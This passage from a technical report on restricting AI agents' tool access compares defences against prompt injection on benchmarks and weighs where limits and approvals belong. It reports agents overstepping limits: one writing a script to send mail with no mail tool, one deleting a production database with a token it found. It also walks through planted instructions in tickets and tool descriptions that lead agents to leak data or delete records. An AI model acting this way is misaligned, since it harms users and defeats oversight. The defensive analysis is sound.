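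*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran Progent on three newer models. The table gives results for the most successful of three attack wordings in AgentDojo, and utility without attacks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 3.0% | 62.6% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 61.5% | 75.7% | 64.0% |
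| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 69.0% | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Progent performed about as well on Qwen as in the original study, but most attacks got through on the other two models. A policy writer that follows planted text and has its expansions approved automatically would produce results like these, though the rates alone don't show that this happened.

The two bad results warrant caution. Li, Wang and colleagues were testing a rival system of their own and had to adapt Progent to their setup. The undefended rates near 100% are also strange, because the same two models followed planted instructions in fewer than 20% of cases in AgentDyn, another benchmark in the same study. Still, the results show that Progent's 1.0% depends on the model that writes the rules, the model that acts, and the setting for approvals, not just on its rule language.

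Their own system, PACE, also compares the values in each call with what the user's request authorises, but it derives that authority from fixed code and policies prepared for each benchmark, without using a model. Its highest attack success rate in AgentDojo was 8.1%, and its utility stayed within three points of the undefended agent's. So rules on parameters can work on these models, at least when people have prepared for the tasks.

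AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes and sometimes has to follow legitimate instructions from outsiders. Writing a policy in advance works badly there, whatever its level of detail:

| Utility in AgentDyn | No defence | Tool filter | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 63.4% | 7.9% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 74.8% | 9.1% | 11.3% |

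Attack success was low under both defences, but an agent that completes one task in ten is of little use. PACE kept 60.5% to 73.6% utility on the full benchmark, but on a subset of 60 cases its utility was half that of the undefended agent. Its advantage may therefore depend on which tasks the test includes.

In MCPTox, where the attack is in a tool's description, a plain list of permitted tools did better than Progent on all three models. In the attacker's best case, attacks succeeded 0.7%, 15.2% and 16.3% of the time under the list, against 8.8%, 20.4% and 46.4% under Progent. The list also led to fewer refusals. Progent's policy writer assumes the tool descriptions are trustworthy and reads them before it writes the first policy, so a poisoned description may reach it when its decisions matter most. A fixed list doesn't depend on a model that a description could mislead. ToolFence avoids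 the problem by giving its policy writer a reviewed copy of the catalogue, much like the pinned descriptions the support company would keep for its labels.

The same study tested Progent on PASB, a benchmark with attacks on a personal agent's memory. On Qwen, Progent cut the success rate of attacks that modify short-term memory from 62.5% to 5.0%, but the rate for attacks that read it fell only from 85.0% to 80.0%. A memory can contain things the user would not want an outsider to see, so local, read-only access isn't always harmless.

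### A fixed ceiling remains untested

The tool filter is the closest thing to a ceiling in these comparisons, but it chooses a new list of tools for each task, while an agent's ceiling stays the same. No published experiment appears to have measured a fixed ceiling of read, write, admin or dangerous by itself.

*SafeHarness* (2026) sorts tools into five ascending tiers (read-only, write, execute, network and destructive) and limits the agent to tools at or below a ceiling. When the system detects an attack, it lowers the ceiling, removing the destructive tools first and then the network tools. Each tool also needs a token that expires and permits a limited number of calls. A test of the whole system would therefore combine the effect of having a ceiling with the effects of lowering it and requiring tokens.

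*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that assigns each coding agent one of four fixed tiers and refuses to install an agent whose tools exceed its tier. Even this system has a parameter-level rule for one tier, under which agents that write documentation may edit files only in folders declared in advance.

Kim and colleagues gave the part of an agent that handles untrusted data fewer privileges, and no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. But their system also kept untrusted data away from the trusted part of the agent and checked how the data was used, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reduced privileges.

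*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested fixed limits on tools, though not risk classes. When forbidden tools remained visible, three models chose them in 48% to 68% of adversarial scenarios, despite instructions not to. The most effective attack was a false claim of authority, such as "I'm the CFO", which worked up to 96% of the time. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rate of forbidden choices to between 4% and 37%, depending on the model. A proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the catalogue necessarily reduced it to zero, because the agent could no longer see them. This is good evidence for enforcing a limit outside the model, but it doesn't show how much harm an agent can do with the tools that remain.

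As a rough guess from AgentDojo's design, a fixed ceiling would add little security. Debenedetti and colleagues chose the tools by working out what the user tasks need, so a single ceiling that lets the office agent finish all 40 of its tasks must permit nearly every office tool, including the one that sends email. Such a ceiling would not stop an attacker from getting the agent to send an email, even when the user had only asked for a summary. The 7.5% attack success rate was measured with the tool filter, so the company can't use it to estimate how well a fixed ceiling would work.

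The filter's result is better evidence for session ceilings. The filter worked best on tasks that only read, and starting each session in read-only mode would protect those same tasks. Once an employee has raised the ceiling to write, the agent can again call every write tool it has been granted, while the filter would have kept only the ones it had picked.

The guess is also unfair to fixed ceilings in one respect. Real catalogues contain powerful tools that a given agent never needs, such as run_sql and set_user_role in the support company's catalogue. An agent's ceiling is mainly meant to block those tools, and a benchmark that includes only the tools its tasks need can't measure that benefit.

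A direct test would take fairly little work because Shavit has already sorted AgentDojo's tools by hand. The remaining steps would be to divide the writes and outward actions into write, admin and dangerous classes, add a few powerful tools that no task needs, and run the same attacks under a fixed ceiling, a session ceiling and rules on parameters.

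## Where should the limit be enforced?

In AgentDojo, every tool call goes through one program, so a check in that program covers everything the agent can do. But a company's agent may have several ways to do the same thing.

When the support agent refunds $40 on order 7731, the request starts in the host program that runs the agent. It may pass through a gateway before it reaches the tool server. The server uses a credential, such as a token or a database password, to send the request to another system, and a database or operating system makes the final change. The company can enforce a limit at any of these five points.

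| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host program | The agent, user, session and proposed parameters | Calls from other programs, and what the tool really does | The agent's developer, or the employee running it |
| Gateway | The tool, the parameters and the caller's identity, for many agents at once | Traffic on other routes, and most of the session | The security or platform team |
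| Tool server | The parameters and the records they refer to | The agent and user, unless the request identifies them | The tool's provider |
| Credential | The account, the operation and often the resource | The reason for the call, and often whether an agent made it | The administrator of the service |
| Database or operating system | The actual change to rows or files | The ticket, the task and usually the user | The system's administrator |

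A credential doesn't check anything itself. The service that accepts it looks up what the holder may do.

The host program has the most context. It can check which ticket the employee opened and refuse a reply to any other. If the agent can run commands on the same machine, the host is also the easiest place to bypass the limit, because the agent may be able to edit the file that contains the rules. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), written by two Microsoft engineers after a year of running an agent with access to production systems, warns that an agent can bypass any control within its reach with one more tool call. Host checks can also have unnoticed gaps. After a guardrail for a coding agent missed a file edit, DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* recommended testing which tools the check covers, what input it receives and what changes on disk.

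A tool server can look up facts that the call doesn't contain, such as who owns order 7731, before it pays a refund. But a limit in the server covers only calls to that server. For example, AWS has an MCP server for managing user accounts and access keys, and its read-only mode prevents any changes through it. Another program with the same credential could still make those changes.

### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

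A system can hide delete_customer by leaving it out of the catalogue, or refuse it by rejecting the call. If the company only hides the tool, the reporting agent is unlikely to propose it, but the server will still run any call that arrives. A planted instruction can give the agent the tool's name and parameters, and some hosts may forward the call even though the tool isn't in the catalogue. Any other program that can reach the server can also send the call.

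Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, found this gap in his own conference demonstration. Three agents shared one MCP server with eight tools. The sales agent's list had four tools, and the finance and inventory agents' lists had two each. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which ran the agents, enforced the lists, so the finance agent could not call the inventory tool even after a prompt injection. Gomez then checked the server's code and found no authentication, so anyone with the server's web address could have called all eight tools while the demonstration was online. He had mistaken a list of tools for control over the data, and now asks who enforces any tool grant "when the caller is not the agent".

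An agent may have another route to the same action even if a server refuses its call. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, the developer bengreenberg retells a story from Michael Forrester of the consulting firm Accenture. An employee wanted an agent to send an email, but the company hadn't given the agent an email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook with the employee's own access. A stored token or a browser already logged in to webmail would also have worked. None of these routes passes through an MCP gateway, so bengreenberg recommends making the decision at the mail service, where they all end.

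Hiding forbidden tools is still worthwhile because it keeps models from proposing calls that would be refused. In Uppala's tests, models often chose forbidden tools they could see. The company should therefore hide each forbidden tool and also refuse calls to it. Refusing calls also leaves a log entry when something tries the tool anyway.

### When run_sql has the wrong label

Suppose someone at the support company labels run_sql as read, because the reporting agent uses it only to look things up. The tool server connects to the database through an account that can also delete records. A planted instruction in a complaint then leads the agent to propose this command:

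```
DELETE FROM customers;
```

The host lets the call through because the tool is labeled read and the agent's ceiling is read. A gateway that uses the same label also lets it through, so one wrong label defeats both checks. The server then forwards the text to the database, which deletes every customer's record because the account has permission to delete records.

The company could instead create a database role that can only read two tables:

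```
CREATE ROLE reporting_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON complaints, orders TO reporting_agent;
```

If the server connects through this role, the database rejects the deletion however the agent words the command, because the database checks the operation it is about to perform. A text pattern in the host would have to match every wording.

| Setup | Looking up complaints | Erasing customers |
|---|---|---|
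| Read label, account that can delete | Runs | Runs |
| Dangerous label, account that can delete | Refused | Refused |
| Read label, read-only role | Runs | Refused |

Correcting the label and using the read-only role both prevent the damage, but only the read-only role lets the reporting agent keep using the tool to do its job.

In many databases, a read-only role can still change data through a SELECT command if it has access to a stored function that runs with its owner's rights. The role can also allow reads that should be blocked. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Evil Martians, 2026) describes an assistant with read-only SQL access that could still return peer review scores, because its direct database queries bypassed the application's rules about who could see them.

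Gomez warns that the general-purpose tools in a Microsoft MCP server for SQL databases weaken function-level policy. An agent that may call read_records can read every table the server exposes, unless rules inside the server restrict it. Limits on tables, columns or rows can prevent this. According to Gomez, the server applies rules for each table and field to every tool.

### Whose identity should the tool use?

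Microsoft's *Designing Least-Privilege Tool Access for AI Agents with Microsoft Foundry*, an October 2026 guide to its platform for building agents, separates the question of whether an agent may call a tool from whether the resulting call may reach the user's data. The company has to answer both questions outside the model.

The guide recommends writing down an agent's limits before connecting any tool. In its example, an agent that reviews invoices may read one approved invoice at a time from a single storage container, but may not list, upload, overwrite or delete anything. It may make at most 20 reads per run, of up to 5 MB each. Microsoft treats a requirement as unenforceable until someone can turn it into a role assignment, a tool's parameter definition or a check at run time.

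The three kinds of control should be enforced at different points. A role on the storage container can prevent deletion however the request arrives. The role can't easily enforce a limit of 20 reads per run, because the storage service has no record of where one run ends and the next begins, so the host or gateway has to keep that count. The guide also advises against tools such as run_sql when the business needs something as specific as get_invoice.

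Microsoft (2026) recommends giving agents in production separate identities when their jobs or permissions differ. If the support and reporting agents shared one account, that account would need the rights of both, so the reporting agent could pay refunds. Separate accounts also let the company shut off or investigate one agent without affecting the other. Microsoft adds that each identity should have a named owner and an explicit purpose.

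When the data belongs to a particular user, the tool should act with that user's delegated rights. This makes the software between the agent and the service more complicated, because it has to store a token for each user. Microsoft (2026) warns that if the software files a token under the wrong key, one user can silently gain another's access.

### Why OAuth scopes are often too broad

Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use a service without knowing the user's password. The application receives a token with one or more scopes, which are short names for kinds of access. A scope tends to cover a whole group of operations, because the service's developers define scopes in advance for all applications and users have to understand them on a consent screen.

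Suppose the support company's payment provider offers only two scopes, payments.read and payments.write. The write scope covers refunds, cancellations and payments to new accounts. The company's policy limits the support agent to refunds of up to $100, but the token that issue_refund uses allows payments of any amount to anyone. The limit holds only while requests go through the tool, so an agent that found the token in a file could bypass it by sending its own request to the provider.

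An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, allows much narrower tokens. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that scopes are sufficient for reading someone's profile but not for transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their extension adds a field, authorization_details, for structured requests. A request for the kettle refund might look like this:

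```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "locations": ["https://payments.example.com/refunds"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "order-7731",
  "maxAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "40.00" }
}]
```

The type determines which other fields the request may contain. The standard defines locations, actions and identifier as common fields, but the payment provider would have to define maxAmount. The server that issues tokens must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise. If someone approves the request, or a stored policy allows it, the server issues a token with these details, and the payment service enforces them. Even if the agent followed a planted instruction, it could no longer use that token to refund $4,000 or a different order.

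Values within one request combine in every possible way. A request with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. An application that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects.

The standard leaves several problems to each service. None of its common fields limits how often an application can use a token, so the provider would have to prevent a second $40 refund itself. There is also no general way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. "Write" may include "read" in one service but not in another, so a gateway that wants to give a sub-agent less access than its parent has to know the rules for each type. An application can look up the names of the types a service supports, but the standard has no format for describing what each type contains. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*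 (Zehavi, 2026) proposes such a format, along with a standard error for requests that lack the necessary details.

The company can't add the extension to another firm's service. If its payment provider supports only scopes, the company can build a small refund service that holds the broad token and accepts only an order number and an amount up to $100. The agent and its host program then never hold a credential that could do more.

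### Controls in Google Cloud and AWS

Google Cloud can enforce something close to a read ceiling. Google's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that a call to a Google Cloud MCP server requires two permissions, one to call tools and another to use the underlying resource. Someone who has permission to call tools but not to read a dataset's description can't get that description through a tool.

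Administrators can also block calls based on the tool's name, its service, the application making the call or whether the tool is read-only. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a policy that blocks every tool not labelled read-only across a project, folder or organisation. The policy treats a missing label as false, so new unlabelled tools stay blocked. Google supplies the labels and runs the servers, so administrators don't have to trust labels from an unknown provider.

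The policy doesn't cover other companies' MCP servers. It also applies only to the permission to call MCP tools, so an agent that reaches a Google service through its ordinary API doesn't trigger the check. The permissions on the resource still apply there, and they also matter for broad tools. SecurityBrief reports an example in which Google limits an account to two BigQuery tools, one that runs SQL and one that runs read-only SQL. It is hard to tell from the first tool's name what it can do, because that depends on the account's rights in the database.

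AWS has stopped using classes to control access to its own MCP server. The server used to have separate permissions for calling read-only and read-write tools, but AWS now states that neither has any effect. An old policy that denied read-write tools therefore no longer blocks anything, and administrators who relied on one have to rewrite it. The service that receives the request now allows or denies it. This suits the server because one of its tools can, according to AWS, run any operation across more than 15,000 APIs. No single class would describe that tool accurately, just as "read" doesn't accurately describe run_sql.

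AWS marks every request that comes through its managed MCP servers so that administrators can treat agents differently from people. One of its sample policies allows an agent to read stored files but blocks deletion when the mark is present. An agent using an employee's role then can't delete a file that the employee could delete by hand. The caller can't forge the mark, since AWS adds it. If a company runs its own MCP server, that server's code has to add an equivalent tag, so the company has to trust the code.

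AWS acknowledges that an agent can avoid this rule if it also has a shell, because it can then delete the file with AWS's command-line program. That request doesn't pass through an MCP server, so it has no mark and the refusal doesn't apply. The role's own permissions apply on both routes, so an agent whose role can't delete files can't delete them through the shell either.

Microsoft is working on limits that can change during a task. In October 2026, it described controls that would let an agent keep reading data after losing permission to change it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks*.

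### Two incidents with overly broad access

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

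The agent had found a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. PocketOS's founder said in a statement quoted by The Daily WTF that nothing had warned the company that the same token could delete stored data. The agent sent the deletion request with curl, a command-line program for web requests. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explained that the request was authenticated, so Railway's system carried it out like any other.

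A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever program the agent used. A sandbox that blocked the agent's access to the file or to Railway's address would also have worked. Removing a "delete database" tool from the agent's catalogue would not have helped, because the agent never used one. An MCP gateway would not have helped either, because it would not have received the request.

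Railway recovered the data. daily.dev summarises the changes that followed, including a 48-hour delay before any deletion becomes permanent. Deletions through Railway's website already had this delay, but those sent by software did not. Whether a deletion could be reversed therefore depended on the route used, which a label on the action alone would not have shown.

The facts of the other incident are disputed. In December 2025, a tool that shows AWS customers their costs stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributes the interruption to misconfigured access controls and says such incidents can happen with any developer tool. A spokesperson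 told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

A role without permission to delete the production environment would have stopped the change, whether the bad decision was Kiro's or the engineer's. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that check is in the host program, and users configure which actions it covers. A rule refusing requests that AWS marks as coming from agents would have helped only if Kiro had worked through one of AWS's managed MCP servers.

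### Placing the support company's limits

A useful rule is to enforce each limit at the last point that still has the information the limit depends on. Later checks cover more routes but have less context.

| Limit | Best enforcement point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replies go only to the open ticket | Host program or gateway | The database doesn't know which ticket the employee opened |
| Refunds stay at or below $100 | Refund service | It handles refunds from every agent and can keep a running total |
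| The reporting agent changes nothing | Database role | The limit depends only on the operation |
| The support agent can't change employees' roles | Credential | The agent never needs that access |

The gateway can still enforce the classes, since it can refuse a call quickly and log a clear reason. The classes can also determine which credential a tool receives. For agents that a company builds itself, AWS recommends requesting a temporary credential with only the permissions the tool needs for each call. The support company could use a simpler version, with one database account for all read tools and another for write tools.

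This would change what happens when someone labels a tool too low. If delete_customer had a read label, it would run through the read account, and the database would refuse the deletion. The first employee with a legitimate privacy request would report that the tool doesn't work, so the company would find the wrong label before an attacker did.

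## Who should approve a dangerous call?

The support agent sometimes has to erase a record, so a read-only account won't work for delete_customer. The company needs a way to allow only the right erasures.

When a call is within the agent's ceiling and grants, the enforcement point can run it, refuse it, ask a person, or ask a classifier, a second model that judges the call. The simplest scheme gives each class one response. The support company would do better to split its write and dangerous classes:

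| Calls by the support agent | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| get_ticket, search_customers | Run | They change nothing |
| issue_refund, up to $100 | Run | A fixed rule can check the amount |
| post_reply, to the open ticket | Ask a classifier | No fixed rule can judge prose |
| delete_customer | Ask a person | It is rare and irreversible |
| set_user_role, run_sql | Refuse | The agent never needs them |

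An "ask a person" rule only works if someone is there to answer. If an agent runs on a Sunday night when nobody is available, the call has to wait or fail.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar mapping in a system where agents run scientific computations. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. It also has to ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

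*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, runs the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person for approval. Safe actions get held up if the categories are too coarse, but categories that are too fine become a burden to maintain.

### How a broad class multiplies prompts

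Suppose the support agent makes 20,000 calls a month, including 12 erasures, 1,500 refunds and 6,000 replies. If a person must approve every dangerous call, the number of prompts depends on which calls the company labels dangerous. The last column assumes each prompt takes ten seconds.

| Tools labelled dangerous | Prompts per month | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| delete_customer | 12 | 2 minutes |
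| delete_customer, issue_refund | 1,512 | 4.2 hours |
| delete_customer, issue_refund, post_reply | 7,512 | 20.9 hours |

The broadest label makes the 12 erasures hard to spot among 7,500 routine requests, even though it looks the most cautious. People who see many similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about the prompts they get from AI agents in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read prompts carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, so a visible class label may help if most prompts don't carry the same one.

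Some users turn the prompts off altogether or write allow rules that skip them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

### Do people stop dangerous commands?

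In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A rate that high can be consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of calls if one in a thousand were dangerous. Testing whether users notice dangerous calls requires deliberately adding some to the prompts they review.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

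| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them.

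People did much better in a study with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with any amount or recipient. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

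The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with 13.6%. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which a participant might reasonably have welcomed. Still, the result suggests that the low rate in Anthropic's study partly reflects the number and wording of the prompts.

Yan also tested a class scheme. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Overall, they blocked 40% of the unrequested actions. It is unclear why they approved more. People who have just written a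 rule may trust whatever gets past it, but Yan also recruited some of this group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Auto mode's three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced as a preview in March, sorts calls into three tiers. They work much like capability classes:

| Tier | Calls | Response | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
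| 1 | Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches | Run | read |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project | Run | write |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, outside tools and new sub-agents | Ask the classifier | dangerous until cleared |

The second tier covers edits inside the project because a programmer can inspect and undo them with version control. Edits elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier. Web fetches are in the third tier even though they change nothing, which avoids the mistake of labelling fetch_page as read. Outside tools are also in the third tier, so the classifier would review even a harmless get_ticket call unless the user had written a rule for it.

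The tiers have gained exceptions since March. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. Claude Code also asks the user for permission the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad call, and removes the tool results because they could contain text planted by an attacker. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

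In March, Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls and missed 17% of the overeager actions. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite a branch's history. At the support company, "close everything for Maria Lopez" could mean closing her tickets or erasing her record.

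OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer refused seven of them, and the agent found a safer route for four of those, so the user was asked about only three. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour.

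### Errors in 10,000 calls

Suppose agents propose 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier misses 17% of the dangerous calls (1.7) and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones (about 40). The closest figures for human approval are that testers stopped 13.6% of planted commands and users reject 3% of ordinary prompts.

| Approver | Dangerous calls missed, out of 10 | Harmless calls stopped, out of 9,990 |
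|---|---|---|
| Person | 8.6 | about 300 |
| Classifier, first stage only | 0.7 | 849 |
| Classifier, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |

These rates come from different tests, so the table is only a rough guide. The testers faced planted commands, while the classifier's 17% comes from real overeager actions, which are probably harder to recognise. That 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 300 is unfair to people because a user may reject a harmless call to have the work done differently.

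The person in this example would also have to answer 10,000 prompts. At five seconds each, that takes almost 14 hours, so the rate of 5% after 50 prompts would be more realistic than 13.6%. The classifier blocks about 48 calls, of which eight are dangerous. If the company sent only those 48 to a person, that person would need to refuse one in six instead of one in a thousand, and could stay alert much more easily, but would never see the 1.7 dangerous calls that the classifier missed.

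### What the classifier doesn't know

Classifiers do much worse when the user's request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files without saying whose files they could delete. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the intended scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were within it. The classifiers in Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions.

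Better models didn't reliably fix this. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% and wrongly blocked 2%. A support company could put such sentences in its standing instructions, such as "Staff may erase a customer's data only if that customer has an approved privacy request."

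A command's text can also hide what the command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files but might delete the source code in another project, depending on a file that the command refers to. They built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and ran auto mode on them with a substitute classifier model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the commands.

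Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a restorable sandbox, then shows a classifier what changed. This reduced harm to 7.8% of tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. The support company could do something similar with run_sql by executing a command inside a database transaction and counting the deleted rows before making the change permanent. It couldn't test a refund or an email this way, because neither can be taken back once sent.

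### When a person should still decide

Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated that advice when it made auto mode the default. Some of its customers work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when the agent works on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews anything the agent is about to send to another team.

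Having a tired reviewer check the commands a classifier allows achieves very little. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through. Human review is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewer does something that the classifier can't.

For delete_customer, the reviewer can open privacy request 310 and check that it came from the Maria Lopez whose record the call would erase. Neither the customer number in the call nor the employee's message is enough to confirm this. With only 12 erasures a month, the reviewer can spend several minutes on each and is unlikely to start clicking "yes" out of habit.

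The prompt should make this check easy. "Run delete_customer with customer_id 20417?" gives the reviewer almost nothing to judge. A better prompt would show the customer's name and email address, the request number, and a warning that the deletion is permanent. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and how to undo it. The company's software should fill in these details from its own records, because a planted instruction could influence what the agent writes.

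Some calls should fail even if a person approves them in the moment. Auto mode has "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The block on the support agent's run_sql calls should work the same way.

### Approving a plan instead of each call

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans in plan mode, compared with 3% of individual calls. Rejecting a plan means choosing "No, keep planning" and asking for changes, so many rejections probably concern the software's design rather than its safety. The difference still suggests that people think more about plans than about individual calls.

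For ticket 4812, the support agent could propose:

```
1. Refund $40 on order 7731
2. Reply to ticket 4812 to confirm the refund
```

The employee makes one decision instead of two and can see why the refund is included. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent system built around shared planning, argues that this early planning clears up ambiguous requests and lets the user watch the agent less closely afterwards.

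People can also rubber-stamp plans. Of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), six skimmed or rushed their reviews and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, found that a plan that merely looks plausible can mislead users into trusting the agent. A long plan for a routine ticket would bring back approval fatigue.

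Approving a plan doesn't make the agent follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by coding agents, in which the agents often departed from the plans they had been given. In Claude Code, approval ends the planning stage and lets the agent start work, usually in auto mode.

To make the approval binding, the company's software would have to turn each step into a narrow grant, as ToolFence does with a user's request. The plan above would permit one refund of $40 on order 7731 and one reply to ticket 4812. Anything else would need a new approval, much as Progent can hold an expanded policy for a person to review. The experiment by Yang and colleagues somewhat supports stating limits this clearly. When the three coding agents repeated 128 tasks with the scope written into each request, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the scope statements were complete and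 correct because the researchers derived them from the answer key.

The agent also has to read the ticket before proposing a refund, so an attacker's text may already have influenced the plan. A refund on order 9002 would look just as reasonable to an employee who read only the plan. The approval screen should therefore show who placed the order next to who opened the ticket.

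## When are harmless tools dangerous together?

Some attacks consist only of calls that look routine. Suppose an attacker opens ticket 4830 with a question about delivery times. Further down is a planted instruction to look up Maria Lopez and include her home address in the answer. If the support agent obeys, it makes three calls:

| Call | Class | Effect in this session |
|---|---|---|
| get_ticket, ticket 4830 | read | Puts the planted instruction into the context |
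| search_customers, "Maria Lopez" | read | Puts her address into the context |
| post_reply, ticket 4830 | write | Sends her address to the attacker |

All three fit within the agent's write ceiling. A rule that allows replies only to the open ticket doesn't help, because the attacker opened that ticket. Changing the labels doesn't help either, because classing search_customers or post_reply as dangerous would stop the agent from doing its ordinary work.

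Neither tool could leak the address without the other. The Model Context Protocol blog similarly says that the risk of an email search tool depends on which other tools the agent has, and that no annotation on the tool can describe this. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the providers don't know which tools will be used together.

Permitted actions can also cause harm together without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The policy may allow both the vendor and the amount, but the agent has committed the company to a contract that nobody authorised.

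### The lethal trifecta

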